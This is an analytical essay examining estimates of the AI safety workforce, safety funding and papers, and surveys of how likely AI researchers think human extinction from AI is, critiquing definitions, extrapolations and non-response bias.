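Not knowing how AI works doesn't necessarily prevent voters and lawmakers from judging its risks. Few airline passengers can explain what keeps an aircraft up, yet they are right to think flying is safe. Even pharmacologists still argue about how paracetamol relieves pain. Regulators can sometimes approve a drug without knowing how it works, because trials show what it does to patients.

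Passengers and patients can rely on planes and medicines they don't understand because other people have checked them. For the same to be true of AI, there must be evidence of what the systems do, collected by people who are independent of the developers and have enough access. Someone must also be able to keep a dangerous system off the market. The public needs good reason to trust these people, and must actually trust them.

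Testers can gather evidence of everyday failures, for example by asking a chatbot a thousand medical questions and counting the wrong answers. Extinction-level risk has no accident record and nobody can run a trial of it, so regulators would have to extrapolate from tests of current systems and rely on arguments that experts dispute. Developers also withhold much of what outside assessors would want to know about their most advanced models.

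In Pew's February 2026 survey, 67% of US adults said they don't trust the government to regulate AI and 59% said they distrust the companies, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). Stanford HAI cites a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries in which a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, against 37% for the United States and 27% for China. People who distrust these institutions may be right, but then they have nobody to delegate decisions about AI to. Misplaced trust is worse, and the Future of Life Institute found that people with low knowledge scores were more likely to rely on the companies for guidance.

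Knowing a little about how AI works still helps people judge whether developers could lose control of a system at all. The fear of losing control probably sounds odd to the third of Americans who think programmers wrote the system's rules.

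## How many people work on reducing existential risk from AI?

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (Stephen McAleese, 2025), the most detailed public count, put the AI safety workforce at about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in September 2025, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. Two half-time researchers count as one FTE. The count covers the staff of organisations that McAleese considered part of the field. Some of those staff work on other harms, and some people who work on extinction-level risk belong to no such organisation, so the total is not the number of people working to prevent human extinction, although it is often quoted that way.

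### Where "only 400 people" came from

Before that update, the usual number was 400, which came from two 2022 estimates. McAleese's first count was 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs. The non-profit 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and encourages people to work on AI risk, raised its estimate from 300 to 400 in December 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000.

*New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working* explains that the calculation combined three sources: AI Watch, a database of organisations and their staff; an estimate by Gavin Leech that included a share of academic computer science; and McAleese's first count, slightly recategorised. The table shows the central value from each.

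| Source | Technical | Governance and strategy |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 | 151 |
| Leech, adapted | 580 | 100 |
| McAleese, adapted | 267 | 81 |
| Geometric mean | 312 | 107 |

The geometric mean (the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together) gives less weight to an extreme value than an ordinary average does. The two means add up to 419, which is rounded to "around 400". The sources differ by a factor of three on technical researchers, mostly because only Leech seriously tried to include universities. The two estimates of 400 aren't independent, because McAleese's count was used in the calculation.

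The estimate took about two days, compared with three or four hours for the earlier figure of 300. The author saw no point in more work because very few people worked on the problem by either estimate. The estimate also left out about 800 people in complementary roles, such as support staff, who would have tripled the total. The confidence interval for that figure of 800 was 2 to 2,357.

The caveats disappeared as the number spread. *Summary of 80k's AI problem profile* describes the 400 as researchers working directly on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, although a quarter of them did governance research or advocacy. In March 2024 a forum user called Vaipan asked how the number had changed, saying it dated from 2020. McAleese answered that his old model had the technical field growing by 28% a year, which would have raised 400 to roughly 580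 by then. He suspected the number in universities had grown faster.

### How McAleese reached 1,100

For the 2025 count, McAleese listed every organisation he could find, 70 technical and 49 non-technical. He estimated each one's full-time-equivalent staff from its team page, LinkedIn profiles and research output, and told a reader that each final estimate was "an intuitive guess based on this information". The largest entries are the UK government's AI Security Institute (50 technical staff and 25 others), the European AI Office (50), Anthropic (40) and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute (40).

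The list is short enough that small mistakes affect the totals. The first version counted Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons, twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. After a reader pointed this out, McAleese merged the two rows into one of 30. The corrected technical rows add up to 629 FTEs, or 604 without three organisations that closed in 2024. The non-technical rows add up to 489, slightly below the 500 in his text. Adding 604 and 489 gives 1,093, the starting point for the corrections below.

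He also fitted an exponential curve to the yearly totals for technical FTEs, which gave 21% annual growth. For non-technical work, he fitted a straight line and described it as growth of about 30% a year. That figure can only be a loose average, because a straight line adds the same number of people every year, so its percentage growth falls as the field gets bigger.

McAleese's yearly totals rely on the drastic simplification that each organisation had its 2025 number of staff in every year since it opened. He therefore counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI company, in every year from 2010, when it started, and they make up more than half of the 56 technical FTEs that the table implies for 2015. A commenter who remembered the field in 2015 would have guessed at most 30 people in all, and McAleese agreed that his own figure was too high. The simplification makes the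 early totals too high and growth look slower than it was.

Comparing the two headline totals overstates growth. Going from 400 to 1,100 in three years would be growth of 40% a year, but the 2025 list is also wider. The organisations on it that already existed in 2022 have 680 FTEs, 386 technical and 294 non-technical, whereas McAleese put non-technical work at only 100 in 2022. The wider list could therefore explain up to half of the apparent fivefold rise in policy and advocacy, and organisations founded since 2022 account for the rest. Growth from 680 to 1,093 would be 17% a year, but that is too low because the 680 includes people those organisations have hired since 2022. The true rate probably lies between 17% and 40%.

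*AI safety fieldbuilding*, an article by 80,000 Hours, reports much faster growth over a longer period, from a few dozen full-time people in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025. That is an increase of about 3,000%, or 54% a year.

### Is 1,100 too low or too high?

McAleese's estimates of 40 safety researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI look low. He based them partly on the companies' research agendas and counted only teams that work full time on safety or interpretability. He accepted that this could miss many staff who do safety work alongside other duties.

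A March 2026 count found far more. For *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), Parmy Olson of Bloomberg asked the companies for their safety headcounts. They refused, so she used Glass.ai, a London firm that searched LinkedIn, company websites and news articles. Mint's reprint, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, reports 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of them, about three times McAleese's figure.

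Glass.ai also used a much wider definition, which included people who protect users' mental health, outsiders who earn rewards for reporting bugs, and fellows on temporary contracts. Even so, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low. Anthropic said that 119 "materially understates" how many of its people work on reducing risks from advanced AI, because safety is part of every key team's job. None of the companies offered a better number, which makes their objections hard to weigh, since a company that wants to look responsible has an incentive to describe ordinary engineering as safety work.

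A company's team can also shrink while the company stays on a list of organisations. In August 2024 a former OpenAI researcher told Fortune that nearly half of the staff who had worked there on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left (Goldman 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Some will have moved to other organisations on McAleese's list, and others may have left the field.

Universities are probably the biggest omission. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research, counts English-language articles on AI safety from 2019 to 2024. Its *AI safety* page ranks Carnegie Mellon University first with 646 and Tsinghua University in Beijing second with 588. McAleese's table has no row for Tsinghua and includes Carnegie Mellon only through Professor Vincent Conitzer's research group, with 8 FTEs. ETO defines safety broadly, but more of the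 people who wrote those articles probably belong in McAleese's count.

Another argument for a higher number is that McAleese's own revisions had all gone upwards. In 2022 he estimated that fewer than 50 people did technical safety research in 2016, but by 2025 his estimate for that same year was more than 100. A commenter inferred that he keeps discovering people who have been in the field for years, and that the true number is therefore 50–100% higher than the current count. McAleese replied that he had found more organisations, but that the assumption of constant staffing had also raised the early figures. Since part of the increase came from this modelling change, 100% is a generous upper bound on the undercount.

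Other entries make the count too high as a measure of work on existential risk. The European AI Office, with 50 FTEs, enforces the European Union's AI law, which mostly concerns more ordinary harms. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Georgetown think tank that houses ETO, has 20 and also studies topics like chips and military competition. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute have 15 each, and both are better known for work on surveillance, workers' rights and corporate power. Together, these four organizations have 100 of the 489 non-technical FTEs.

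Staff at two organisations have corrected McAleese's figures, one upwards and the other downwards. The first put the technical staff of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley at 18, rather than McAleese's 10. The second thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people McAleese listed at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge work on the governance of very advanced AI.

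The table shows the total under each of the larger corrections. The last column extrapolates to October 2026, assuming that growth continued for thirteen months at McAleese's rates of 21% for technical and 30% for non-technical FTEs.

| Version of the count | September 2025 | October 2026 (extrapolated) |
|---|---|---|
| McAleese's rows as they stand | 1,093 | 1,390 |
| Without the four broader bodies | 993 | 1,260 |
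| With Glass.ai's figure for the companies | 1,361 | 1,630 |
| With 50% more technical staff | 1,395 | 1,760 |
| With twice the technical staff | 1,697 | 2,130 |

The Glass.ai row replaces McAleese's figure of 105 technical and non-technical FTEs at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic with Glass.ai's figure of 373. The row mixes dates because the 373 already describes March 2026 and is not extrapolated. The assumed growth rate affects the total about as much as some of the corrections do. McAleese's rows would reach about 1,300 by October 2026 at 17% growth a year, and about 1,570 at 40%.

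Besides removing the four organisations, a strict count would have to estimate how much of each remaining person's job concerns existential risk. Interpretability, for example, accounts for 122 of the 604 technical FTEs, and a company may pay for it because customers want to know why a model rejected a loan application. The number of people working mainly to reduce existential risk could therefore be well below 993, although nobody has published such a count.

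In February 2026, 80,000 Hours estimated that "a few thousand people" were working on the most important risks from advanced AI. Its article *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* calls 1,100 a likely undercount because that figure covers only organisations that brand themselves as working on AI safety. The four bodies above show that this isn't quite right, but the count does miss people in universities, and doubling McAleese's technical count and adding a year's growth already gives two thousand. A total of a few thousand is harder to reconcile with another 80,000 Hours article, *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, which puts alignment and control at around 1,000 people and many other AI risks in the tens. Those figures don't add up to a few thousand unless people in governance make up most of the difference.

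### How the definition of safety changes the count

Research papers are easier to count than people, but the count also depends on what qualifies as safety. ETO found no accepted definition of AI safety research and had to write its own. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* explains that this definition is broad and isn't limited to existential risk. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* lists algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning (tampering with training data) among the main clusters.

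On that definition, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023. Annual output rose by 312% over the period, but safety still made up about 2% of AI research. If each article took one person a full year, which is only a guess for illustration, an average of 7,500 people would have been working on safety during those six years, about seven times McAleese's total.

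*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* gives a more recent figure from a narrower set of papers, those accepted by three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026. It used a language model to classify each paper by its title and abstract, and counted 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as safety papers. The share grew from 0.3% in 2019 to 1.5% in 2023, then jumped to 4.2% in 2024 and reached 8.3% in 2026. Only 215 of the safety papers date from 2019 to 2023. ETO's total is much higher partly because it searched a far larger collection of research, and partly because it used a much broader definition of safety.

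The share of conference papers about AI safety rose about 25-fold in seven years. At 21% a year, the number of technical staff would have grown less than fourfold in that time. Part of the difference must come from researchers outside the listed organisations who have started to write about safety, which supports the view that the staff count is too low. Some of it may come from relabelling existing kinds of work as safety. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* finds that interpretability is the largest subfield, and researchers were studying how neural networks work long before this was commonly called safety. The AI governance label has certainly spread among researchers. McAleese found 45 people who listed it as an interest on Google Scholar in 2022, and over 300 in 2025.

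Papers also give a distorted picture of the companies. Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to sort the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. It found that safety's share was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI, the opposite of their reputations. Readers soon pointed out that it had missed many of Anthropic's safety posts, which appear on a separate site, and that DeepMind publishes a lot of natural science, which makes its safety share look small. More importantly, the companies seldom publish research that would help a competitor build a better model, but they publish safety research fairly freely. Safety's share of published work can therefore rise even if its share of staff doesn't change, which may also help explain the rise at the conferences.

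Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) shows how much a broad definition of AI safety can cover. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers on AI or machine learning that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers found by following citations from 11 influential works, then screened about 2,800 results down to 383. They sorted these into eight groups by the risk each paper addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training images or corrupted inputs that make a classifier fail. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, and only some of its papers discussed existential risk directly.

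An engineer who makes a medical scanner's software handle blurred images counts as a safety researcher by this standard but not by McAleese's. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh think the wide definition is right. They argue that equating safety with existential risk excludes researchers with other motives, misleads the public about the field and creates resistance to safety measures among people who doubt the existential arguments. They also say existential risk remains an important subject for research.

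The review's method favours its conclusion, though. "Robust" is a standard word in statistics for methods that tolerate noisy data, so searching for it finds many papers about noise. The search, run in November 2023, also mostly excluded preprints and online forums, where much of the work on existential risk appears. The review is good evidence that many people do work that deserves to be called AI safety, but it can't be used to estimate what share of today's safety researchers work on existential risk.

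### How much money goes to safety

Funding estimates are less reliable than headcounts. *Safety Spending at Scale*, a page on a wiki about AI risk, puts global safety spending at $700 million to $1.25 billion a year, against more than $100 billion invested in making AI more capable. It gives the ratio as roughly 100 to 1 or 150 to 1, with the caveat that the figures depend entirely on what counts as safety spending. It also cites a model that starts from about $500 million a year for safety research. None of these figures is an audited total, and AI companies, which probably spend the most on safety, don't publish how much they spend.

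Dividing the spending by the headcount gives a rough check. If 1,093 people accounted for all the spending, each would cost between $640,000 and $1.14 million a year. That is possible for researchers who use a lot of computing power but implausible for staff at a think tank or campaign group. With 3,000 people, each would cost $230,000 to $420,000, a more ordinary amount. The spending estimate therefore fits a few thousand people better than 1,100, provided the spending and headcount estimates define the field in the same way.

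In its 2022 profile, 80,000 Hours made the older claim that capabilities research gets about 1,000 times as much money as safety, which is ten times the 100 to 1 ratio. The imbalance in people is smaller, since the 373 safety staff Glass.ai found at the four companies are 3.4% of employees, or about one in 30. Comparing money exaggerates the difference because so much capabilities spending goes on chips and data centres.

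### Does a small headcount show neglect?

80,000 Hours argues that because so few people work on risks from AI, each additional person can make a bigger difference. Its reasoning is that the first people in a field take up the most promising problems and later arrivals get what is left. In a simple model, progress grows with the logarithm of the number of people, *N*, so an extra person adds an amount proportional to 1/*N*. If the field has 3,000 people rather than 1,093, one more person then contributes about 64% less. An error of several-fold in the headcount would therefore matter to someone choosing a career, but the corrections that produce 993 or 1,361 hardly change the conclusion.

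80,000 Hours illustrated how few people work on reducing existential risk from AI by comparing their number with the staff of The Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity with 3,000 to 4,000 employees, and the World Health Organization, which has more than 8,000. These organisations show that society can employ far more people on a problem when it wants to. But the charity's employees include people who manage land and the WHO's include people who run health programmes, whereas most people in McAleese's count do research or policy work. When a reader compared AI safety with the much larger number of people in climate-related work, another reader similarly objected that most "green jobs" have nothing to do with research.

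McAleese preferred to compare the field with large technical projects. He listed about 3,000 researchers on the Human Genome Project, 2,000 engineers and scientists on the ITER fusion reactor and 3,000 researchers on site at CERN, the particle physics laboratory. He concluded that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. His numbers came from ChatGPT with web search, so they are approximate. More importantly, he picked projects that had a clear goal and central management, and most of them succeeded. The genome researchers knew what a finished sequence would look like, while AI safety researchers disagree about what would count as solving their problem. Headcount alone also seems a poor guide to progress, since his examples included both the Apollo programme, with about 400,000 people, and Newton, who worked out gravitation alone.

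The number of safety researchers is probably best compared with the number of people making AI systems more capable, because safety researchers have to keep up with them. The closest available measure is the staffing ratio of one in 30 at the four companies, though it is flawed. The evidence conflicts on whether safety's share is rising or falling. One of McAleese's readers estimated that capabilities work was growing by 30–40% a year, faster than McAleese's estimate of 21% for technical safety, which would mean that safety's share of the workforce was falling. But safety's share of conference papers has risen steeply. Both could be true if companies are hiring quickly and publishing less of their work.

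The field can look crowded when compared with a smaller group. In a discussion of the 80,000 Hours profile *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, a commenter guessed that about 10% of effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good) worked full time on existential risk from AI. The commenter thought this proportion was high. Someone replying in *Is AI safety still neglected?* wrote that the problem is much less neglected than it was, but still more neglected than cancer research or climate change.

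More safety researchers may not produce proportionally more progress. Olson notes that a core team of roughly a dozen people did most of DeepMind's Nobel-winning work on protein folding, at a company with about 4,000 employees. If safety depends on a few ideas of that kind, another thousand researchers may help less than one unusual team, but the number of researchers matters much more if safety depends on testing every new model for thousands of possible failures.

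A shortage of experienced people may also be the main limit on the field. In spring 2026, AI safety training fellowships expected to turn out 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, more than McAleese's entire count. Many of them were at the start of their careers, and organisations had too few senior researchers to supervise them. The logarithmic formula treats everyone as interchangeable, so it doesn't reflect how little another graduate adds in this situation, or that another good supervisor could make several others productive.

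Some people doubt that safety teams at AI companies help at all. A reader of Finke's analysis argued that none of the companies was doing work that could prevent extinction, and that the world would be slightly safer without their safety teams because the companies would be easier to shut down. On that view, McAleese should subtract 105 FTEs, whereas Glass.ai's figures would add 268. By contrast, *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025) finds that corporate research already concentrates on aligning and testing models before release. The paper considers AI's effects on users and society after release to be neglected.

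Emphasising how neglected the field is may also discourage the people it wants to attract. In response to the 2022 estimate, one commenter warned that it sets the few hundred who work "directly" on existential risk against everyone else. The estimate leaves out many researchers who do technically identical work for other reasons, even though growing numbers of them were becoming concerned about powerful AI on their own.

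## How many AI researchers take extinction risk seriously?

In December 2024, 51% of the AI researchers who answered a large survey gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Nine out of ten people invited did not reply. In another survey, of more than 4,000 researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern about AI. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article from a Hungarian business news site, reports both figures and points out that the second doesn't refute the first, since the research teams asked different people different questions.

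### The AI Impacts surveys, 2016 to 2024

The 51% comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences four times. Its paper *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the fourth survey, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

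In the first survey, researchers imagined a world with "high-level machine intelligence", machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the 2017 paper on the results, gives medians of 20% for extremely good, 25% for good, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad and 5% for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The medians add up to only 80% because each was calculated separately, so together they don't describe a typical researcher's view. Half of respondents also thought it unlikely that AI would set off an "intelligence explosion", a rapid spiral of self-improvement. Many of those who gave extinction a few per cent therefore apparently didn't accept one of the best-known arguments that AI could cause it.

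The median probability given for an extremely bad outcome was 5% again in 2022, according to AI Impacts. In 2022 and 2023 the project also asked about extinction directly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the 2023 survey used three versions of this question and showed each participant one. The general version was about how likely future advances in AI are to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Another added "within the next 100 years", and the third was about how likely humans' inability to control advanced AI is to cause the same outcome. The median was 5% for the first two and 10% for the third. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

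AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods argues that the finding is robust because differently worded questions produced similar answers. But those answers are logically inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined. Yet naming this cause doubled the median, probably because it made extinction easier to imagine. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves.

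All three versions of the question count permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so the answers measure existential risk, and AI Impacts can't tell how much of the 5% or 10% is for extinction alone.

In the 2024 survey, the median for the general question was 10%, up from 5% about a year earlier. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% (quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026)) to 18.3%. Concern probably did grow, but the change in the mean is a better guide to how much. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median jumps from one round number to the next. If 49% of respondents say 10% or more and everyone else says 5% or less, the median is 5%. If two more people in every hundred move up to 10%, the median becomes 10%.

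The answers are also very spread out. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that a quarter of the 2024 respondents gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything and that outsiders have no consensus to defer to. That seems right about the probability of extinction, but there was more agreement on whether to do more research. In 2016, 48% of respondents wanted society to give more priority to research on minimising the risks of AI and 12% wanted less, according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). By December 2024, 72% wanted more. But minimising the risks of AI includes making medical software reliable, so people can support it without thinking about extinction.

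High estimates of the risk often come from people who are optimistic overall. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% of participants thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists, or about a third of all participants, still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

Researchers can give a high estimate of extinction risk without wanting AI to slow down. AI Impacts asked in 2024 what speed of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic. Of those who answered, 34% chose faster progress, 34% chose slower progress and 29% chose the current speed. If these people were similar to those who answered the extinction questions, at least a third of those who put the risk at 10% or more did not want slower progress.

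These answers predate the events of 2026, and there is little newer evidence. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 published researchers in early October 2026. Nearly 40% wanted the most advanced systems developed more slowly. 30% found it very plausible that AI that can improve itself could be a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about ten points, so the poll can't show whether opinion has changed since 2024.

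### What the missing answers could hide

AI Impacts sent the fourth survey to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of five conferences or in one journal. It received 2,052 responses, a rate of about 10%, compared with 15% in 2023 and 17% in 2022. It analysed 1,580 of the responses after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

Two bounds show how much the missing answers could matter. Let *r* be the response rate and *s* the share of respondents who hold a view. If none of the nonrespondents hold it, the share among everyone invited is *r* × *s*. If all of them do, the share is *r* × *s* + (1 − *r*). The table applies these bounds to the view that the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction is at least 10%.

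| Survey | Response rate | Share of respondents | Lowest possible share of those invited | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, question with the lowest share | 15% | 38% | 6% | 91% |
| 2023, question with the highest share | 15% | 51% | 8% | 93% |
| 2024, three versions combined | 10% | 51% | 5% | 95% |

The gap between the lowest and highest possible share is always 1 − *r*, where *r* is the response rate, however many people take part. The 2023 survey had nearly four times as many respondents as the 2022 survey, which reduced random error, but its gap is slightly wider because its response rate was lower.

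Either extreme is implausible because it would require everyone who didn't reply to agree, but a moderate difference between respondents and non-respondents would also change the result. If non-respondents in 2024 were half as likely as respondents to give a chance of 10% or more, the share among everyone invited would be 28%. If they were one and a half times as likely, it would be 74%. The claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance therefore depends on respondents and non-respondents having similar views.

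There is some evidence that researchers who responded and those who didn't are alike in other ways. Korzekwa and the rest of the 2023 survey team found that most groups responded at similar rates, which makes a large distortion less likely. But the team could only compare characteristics it knew for everyone on the list, and it couldn't find out how worried the researchers who didn't respond were.

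The bias could go in either direction. Researchers who worry about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about its future than those who find the subject silly. But AI Impacts thinks its 2024 sample probably includes too few people from the companies that build frontier models, because those companies publish less than they used to. Some of their staff are worried, and 1,171 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter calling for the means to slow AI development deliberately. The signatories were also self-selected, so the letter doesn't show what their colleagues think.

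A better design would invite fewer people and put more effort into getting each of them to reply. One proposal, made when readers debated non-response bias in the 2023 results posted by AI Impacts, was to use a smaller sample and pay respondents more. If AI Impacts invited 500 researchers at random and paid enough for 350 to reply, a result of 51% would put the true share among those invited between 36% and 66%. Random error would add about five points on either side. The range would still be wide, but it would be far narrower than 5% to 95% and would require less than a quarter as many answers as the 2024 survey.

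### Why only 3% name it as their main concern

In a 2025 University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers, 3% named existential risk when an open question asked for their main concern. The team defined risk broadly, as a possible threat to anything people value, including livelihoods, markets and democracy as well as health and the environment.

Asking the same people for the probability of extinction and for their main concern can produce very different numbers. Suppose a researcher thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction and a 95% chance of flooding elections with fake videos. AI Impacts would count her among the 51%. If the London team asked for her main concern, she could reasonably say fake videos, because she is nearly sure of them and they are already happening. She would name extinction only if she weighed each harm by how bad it would be, which she isn't asked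 to do. People answering an open question may also overlook remote possibilities because they have no list to remind them, whereas anyone who reads a question about human extinction has to think about it at least briefly.

The same pattern appears within the 2024 AI Impacts survey, so a difference between the two samples can't be the whole explanation. When AI Impacts asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 83% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" for AI making false information such as deepfakes easier to spread, 77% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and only 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Respondents could worry about as many scenarios as they liked, so 46% is much higher than 3%, but the order fits what the London team found.

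Non-response is an even bigger problem for the 3%. AI Impacts criticises the London survey for its 4% response rate and for excluding a fifth of the completed questionnaires. By the formula above, the share of invited researchers whose main concern is existential risk could be from about 0.1% to 96%. AI Impacts isn't neutral, because people cite the London survey against its own, and its own 10% isn't much better. But the criticism is fair, and anyone who rejects one result because of non-response should be just as wary of the other.

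Specialists in AI risk don't agree on a ranking either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasoning and then revise their answers. Its 272 participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, MIT researchers ran three rounds in late 2025, covering 24 risks. The panel judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Yet when the experts named their top three concerns, only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice. If they had picked at random, about 12.5% would have chosen each risk.

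The panel's probabilities are less alarming than they look beside those from AI Impacts, because the panel set a far lower bar for catastrophe. It counted any losses above $100 billion, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify. A newspaper could truthfully report from either study that experts see a more than 10% chance of catastrophe from AI, and readers couldn't tell whether that meant large financial losses or something like the end of humanity.

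### The people who work on the risk

People who answered a survey in February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, were far more worried. Among the 59 whose answers the organisers published, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The lowest estimate was 5%, the same as the median for conference authors in 2023. Nine of the 59 said 70% or more.

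The organisers, from the Centre for Effective Altruism, had invited people they regarded as leaders and key thinkers in AI safety and existential risk. People who think the risk is tiny rarely reach that position. The 59 had also agreed to let the organisers publish their answers, which may have filtered the group again. One critic thought the organisers had chosen people partly for sharing a set of ideas, and that those invited represented perhaps 30% of thinking in the field. The organisers accepted that a meeting on existential risk will select for people who worry about it, but disagreed with the critic about how much the reading material had influenced the answers.

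The question also differs from the AI Impacts one in that it doesn't mention AI as the cause, so a nuclear war or an engineered plague would count too. That tends to raise the estimates, while the 2100 deadline tends to lower them, since the general AI Impacts question has no time limit. Some respondents also treated extinction and permanent disempowerment very differently. One put extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not even make the future bad.

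Even the choice to attend a talk can produce a large selection effect. Before a public event at Harvard University, the organisers asked the audience an adapted version of the general AI Impacts question, and the average answer was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* suggests several reasons why this differs from the AI Impacts result, including the self-selected audience, the changed wording and more than two years of progress in AI.

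Most of the individual estimates in the news come from people who chose to work on the problem. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. According to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the odds to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%, which he finds absurdly high. Irving and Nanda spoke in a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, which admits that it found people through its own contacts and included too many members of safety teams.

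### Why a researcher might say 5% and work on something else

If a researcher's 5% is entirely for extinction, she expects 415 million deaths on average from a population of 8.3 billion. She might still keep working on translation software, because her choice of job also depends on how much difference she thinks she could make. A career that removed one millionth of the risk would save 415 lives on average, which is more than most careers do. But she may think that safety research doesn't work, or that it does harm by helping companies build dangerous systems sooner. The extinction questions don't cover this, so two people who both answer 5% can disagree completely about what to do.

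The people Palisade interviewed disagreed in the same way. Nanda said he would leave Google DeepMind if he didn't believe his work there directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many AI experts have had little exposure to the core concepts of safety research, so many conference authors may not know enough about it to judge whether it works.

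Others may have causes they care about more. A researcher who builds models to find new antibiotics can believe the 5% estimate and still think she does more good where she is. Even someone who worries about extinction might agree with her, because she trained in biology and other people are better placed to work on controlling AI.

Researchers who wanted to work on extinction risk would also have to find jobs. If half of those invited to the 2024 survey wanted to do this work, there would be about 10,000 of them, nine times the 1,100 or so full-time equivalents that McAleese counted in the whole of AI safety. Someone in mid-career would usually have to give up a research programme, students and perhaps a permanent post to compete with recent graduates for one of these jobs. Wanting other people to do more safety research requires no such sacrifice, which may help explain why 72% were in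 favour of it.

A researcher who answers 5% may also put little trust in that number. She gave it because the survey asked for one, and it might mean only that she can't rule extinction out. In 2024 respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of existing by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead about the automation of every occupation, the date was 2098, although machines that do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. If wording can move a forecast by 56 years, it would be rash to plan a career around the difference between 1% and 5%. AI Impacts warns that nobody knows how accurate experts are on questions like these.

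Some researchers reject such estimates altogether. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable, meaning that some observation could prove them wrong. A 10% chance of extinction within a decade fails this test in practice, because survival would be consistent with a forecast that gave it a 90% chance, and nobody would be left to check the forecast after extinction. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University with a second doctorate in microbiology, objects to the details. He argues that making a virus that could wipe out humanity would take a long sequence of delicate laboratory steps, and that one mistake can ruin the whole attempt.

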